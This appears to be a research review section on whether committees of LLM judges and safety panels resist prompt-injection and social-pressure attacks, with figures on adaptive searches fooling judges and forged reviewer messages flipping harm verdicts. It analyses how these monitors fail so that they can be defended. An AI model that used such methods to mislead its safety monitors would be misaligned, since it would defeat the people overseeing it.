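### Do mixed committees resist attack better?

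The most encouraging results for combining different models come from committees of judges. In Maloyan and Namiot's prompt-injection study, the adaptive search succeeded 43% to 74% of the time against single judges, 26.8% against five-model committees and 19.3% against seven-model committees. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the study, adds a figure of 39.4% for three-model committees. The committees decided by majority vote, or by the median when the judges gave scores.

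The attack reportedly fooled a committee of five judges only 26.8% of the time. Maloyan suggests that voting is more effective when judges have different architectures because they make different errors, but this can't be the whole explanation. Three of the five judges failed more than half the time, and voting makes things worse when most members usually fail. If the five had failed independently at their measured rates, the attack would have fooled at least three of them about 66% of the time.

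Much of the gap may come from how success is defined. The rates for single judges also count attacks that only moved a score. The search reversed a verdict less often, 24% to 54% of the time depending on the judge. If the judges failed independently at those rates, a five-member committee would fail about 26% of the time. So if the committee figures count only reversed verdicts, they are close to what independence predicts, but part of the apparent improvement over single judges comes from the stricter measure.

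Maloyan and Namiot report that mixed committees were significantly more robust than committees of a single architecture, but the thesis supports this only with preliminary experiments. A mixed committee may also do better simply because it includes stronger models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were much harder to fool than the open judges, so adding them to a group of Gemma models would help even if all the models made similar errors. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would need to compare committees whose members are equally robust on their own.

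The adaptive search also used feedback from individual models. Neither work reports a search that targeted the committee's vote, so an attacker who optimised against the whole committee may achieve well above the 19.3%.

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares mixed committees with several copies of one model in more detail. Each committee had three small open models, which decided by majority vote whether other models' answers were harmful. Chen, Cai and colleagues compared all 20 possible trios from a pool of six judges with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, using reference labels from a much larger Qwen model. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and the figures for mixed committees are medians over the 20 trios.

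| Model that wrote the answers | Precision, mixed | Precision, copies | Harmful answers caught, mixed | Harmful answers caught, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 52.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% | 23.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 21.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% | 32.8% | 49.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 36.6% |

Mixing judges mostly changed the balance between false alarms and missed harm. On the two GLM models, the typical mixed committee was more precise but caught fewer harmful answers, while on the two Qwen models it was less precise but caught more. On Phi-4, it was slightly less precise and caught clearly fewer. Diversity helped in some individual cases. For example, all three copies of Llama missed one harmful story that two members of a mixed trio flagged.

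The comparison also assumes that Llama is a typical judge, because the only single-model committee used Llama. The mixed committees might have looked better against copies of a weaker judge. The 5,000 prompts included some known jailbreaks, but the prompts were fixed, and nobody tried to write answers that would get past the judges. Chen and colleagues present the system as a way to decide which answers need closer review, not as a complete safeguard, which is reasonable given how much harm the committees missed.

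*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studies ordinary tasks and does more to separate the effect of model diversity from that of model quality. Chen first formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of different strengths. On a difficult set of questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

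In another test, Chen drew members from a group of models with similar accuracy and compared them with repeated answers from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. Three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best one. On mathematics problems the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Diversity therefore seems to help a little when the members are about equally good, but differences in their accuracy can easily outweigh that benefit.

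Models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company. On the same difficult questions, the average correlation was 0.40 for models from the same company and 0.38 for models from different companies. On an easier mix of tasks, the averages were 0.53 and 0.46. A developer who chooses ensemble members by company alone may therefore gain little independence.

### Prompts that defeat every member

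With three or more models, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all prompts, and no two models' failures are correlated, so each pair fails together on a quarter of prompts. A quarter of the prompts could cause no failures, while each remaining quarter causes a different pair to fail. All three models would then never fail on the same prompt. Alternatively, all three could fail on one quarter of the prompts, while a different single model fails on each remaining quarter.

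Chen uses this fact to argue that developers should measure joint failure directly. All 67 models in the study, which came from 21 providers and ranged from leading commercial systems to small open ones, gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The rate predicted from the correlations between all pairs of models was 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates also grew as Chen added models.

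A simple model explains why more members eventually stop helping. Suppose a share π of prompts defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is:

P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) aᵐ

With π = 5% and a = 20%, a single model fails on 24% of prompts, two models both fail on 8.8%, three all fail on 5.8% and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%. For an ensemble of chatbots, π would be the share of attack prompts that work on every model, and an adaptive attacker would try to increase it.

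At least one of 52 models was right on every one of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and asked for free responses, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Multiple choice gives a large group of models many chances to guess correctly. Chance refusals might protect a large ensemble in a similar way, provided that one refusal is enough to block a response and the jailbreak hasn't made refusal very unlikely in every member.

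Shared errors are worse for a majority vote when the models choose the same wrong answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four three-model ensembles on 200 radiology questions with four or five options each. On average, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, and on 6.5% when they also received passages from a medical reference site.

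This kind of agreement would be rare if models made errors independently. The 34 models in the study were wrong on 26.5% of questions on average. If three models with that error rate failed independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would pick the same wrong option even less often. Yet in one ensemble of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, the members agreed on a wrong answer to 7% of the questions, or 9% with the reference passages. These wrong answers would look especially trustworthy because they were unanimous.

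As with the jailbreak requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, some questions were much harder than others for nearly all the models. On each of the 15 questions that most often produced clinically dangerous errors, between 53% and 97% of the models made one. The four ensembles made fewer dangerous errors than the average model, but on average they did no better than their best member.

Shared error can also be expressed as the number of independent members that would provide as much information as the actual committee. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports Kohli's finding that a panel of nine judges carried about as much independent information as two. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent votes among n votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine votes to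 two, and Chen measured correlations of about that size between current models.

The experiments by Chen and by Wind and colleagues show that separately developed models can share failures even when no attacker is trying to cause them. However, those failures were wrong answers to mathematics and radiology questions, which are not the same as harmful answers.

### Misleading text that every member reads

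A shared input can also make an ensemble's members fail together when their errors would otherwise differ. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to label content as safe or unsafe. Each model then labeled each item again after reading a message in which six invented reviewers all gave the wrong label. In the control condition, the reviewers abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

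| Error | Reviewers abstain | Reviewers give the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged, average model | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Harmless items flagged, panel | 43.0% | 100% |
| Harmful items missed, average model | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Harmful items missed, panel | 6.3% | 7.7% |

Voting amplified the false alarms because most models made them, but it corrected most of the failures to spot harm because most models still recognised it. Even the control message increased false alarms. Without any message, the panel flagged only 21.6% of the harmless items.

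That 21.6% was well above the 8.6% expected from independent errors, probably because some harmless items look dangerous to many models. With the misleading message, the panel did about as badly as it would have if the models had erred independently at their new, higher error rates. The message made each model wrong so often that voting could no longer help, without needing to make the models' errors more correlated. A jailbreak that works on most of an ensemble's members would have the same effect.

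The message made the models too cautious much more often than it made them miss harm. When the invented reviewers disagreed with a model's earlier verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. This is reassuring for a panel that screens for harmful content, although an attacker could still make the panel useless by causing false alarms.

A message in which a single invented senior reviewer called a harmful item safe was more dangerous. It led Qwen2.5-7B to abandon 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B to abandon 76%. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B each abandoned about a third, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B abandoned none. If the six models changed their verdicts independently at these rates, the panel, which needs four votes to flag an item, would miss about 44% of the harmful items that all six had first flagged, even with two models that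 never changed their verdicts.

These messages were fixed, so an attacker who tailored the wording to the panel might do better. Newer commercial models were not always more resistant. In a small test with harmless items, messages from invented reviewers changed 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct verdicts and 12% to 58% of the newer GPT-5.4-mini's, depending on the data set.

Hu and Qu suggest keeping each model's context separate, or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the models read shared text. In a mixture of agents, one model's answer or a false summary can influence the other models. Separate contexts would prevent this, but they would not stop a jailbreak in the user's prompt, which every model has to read.
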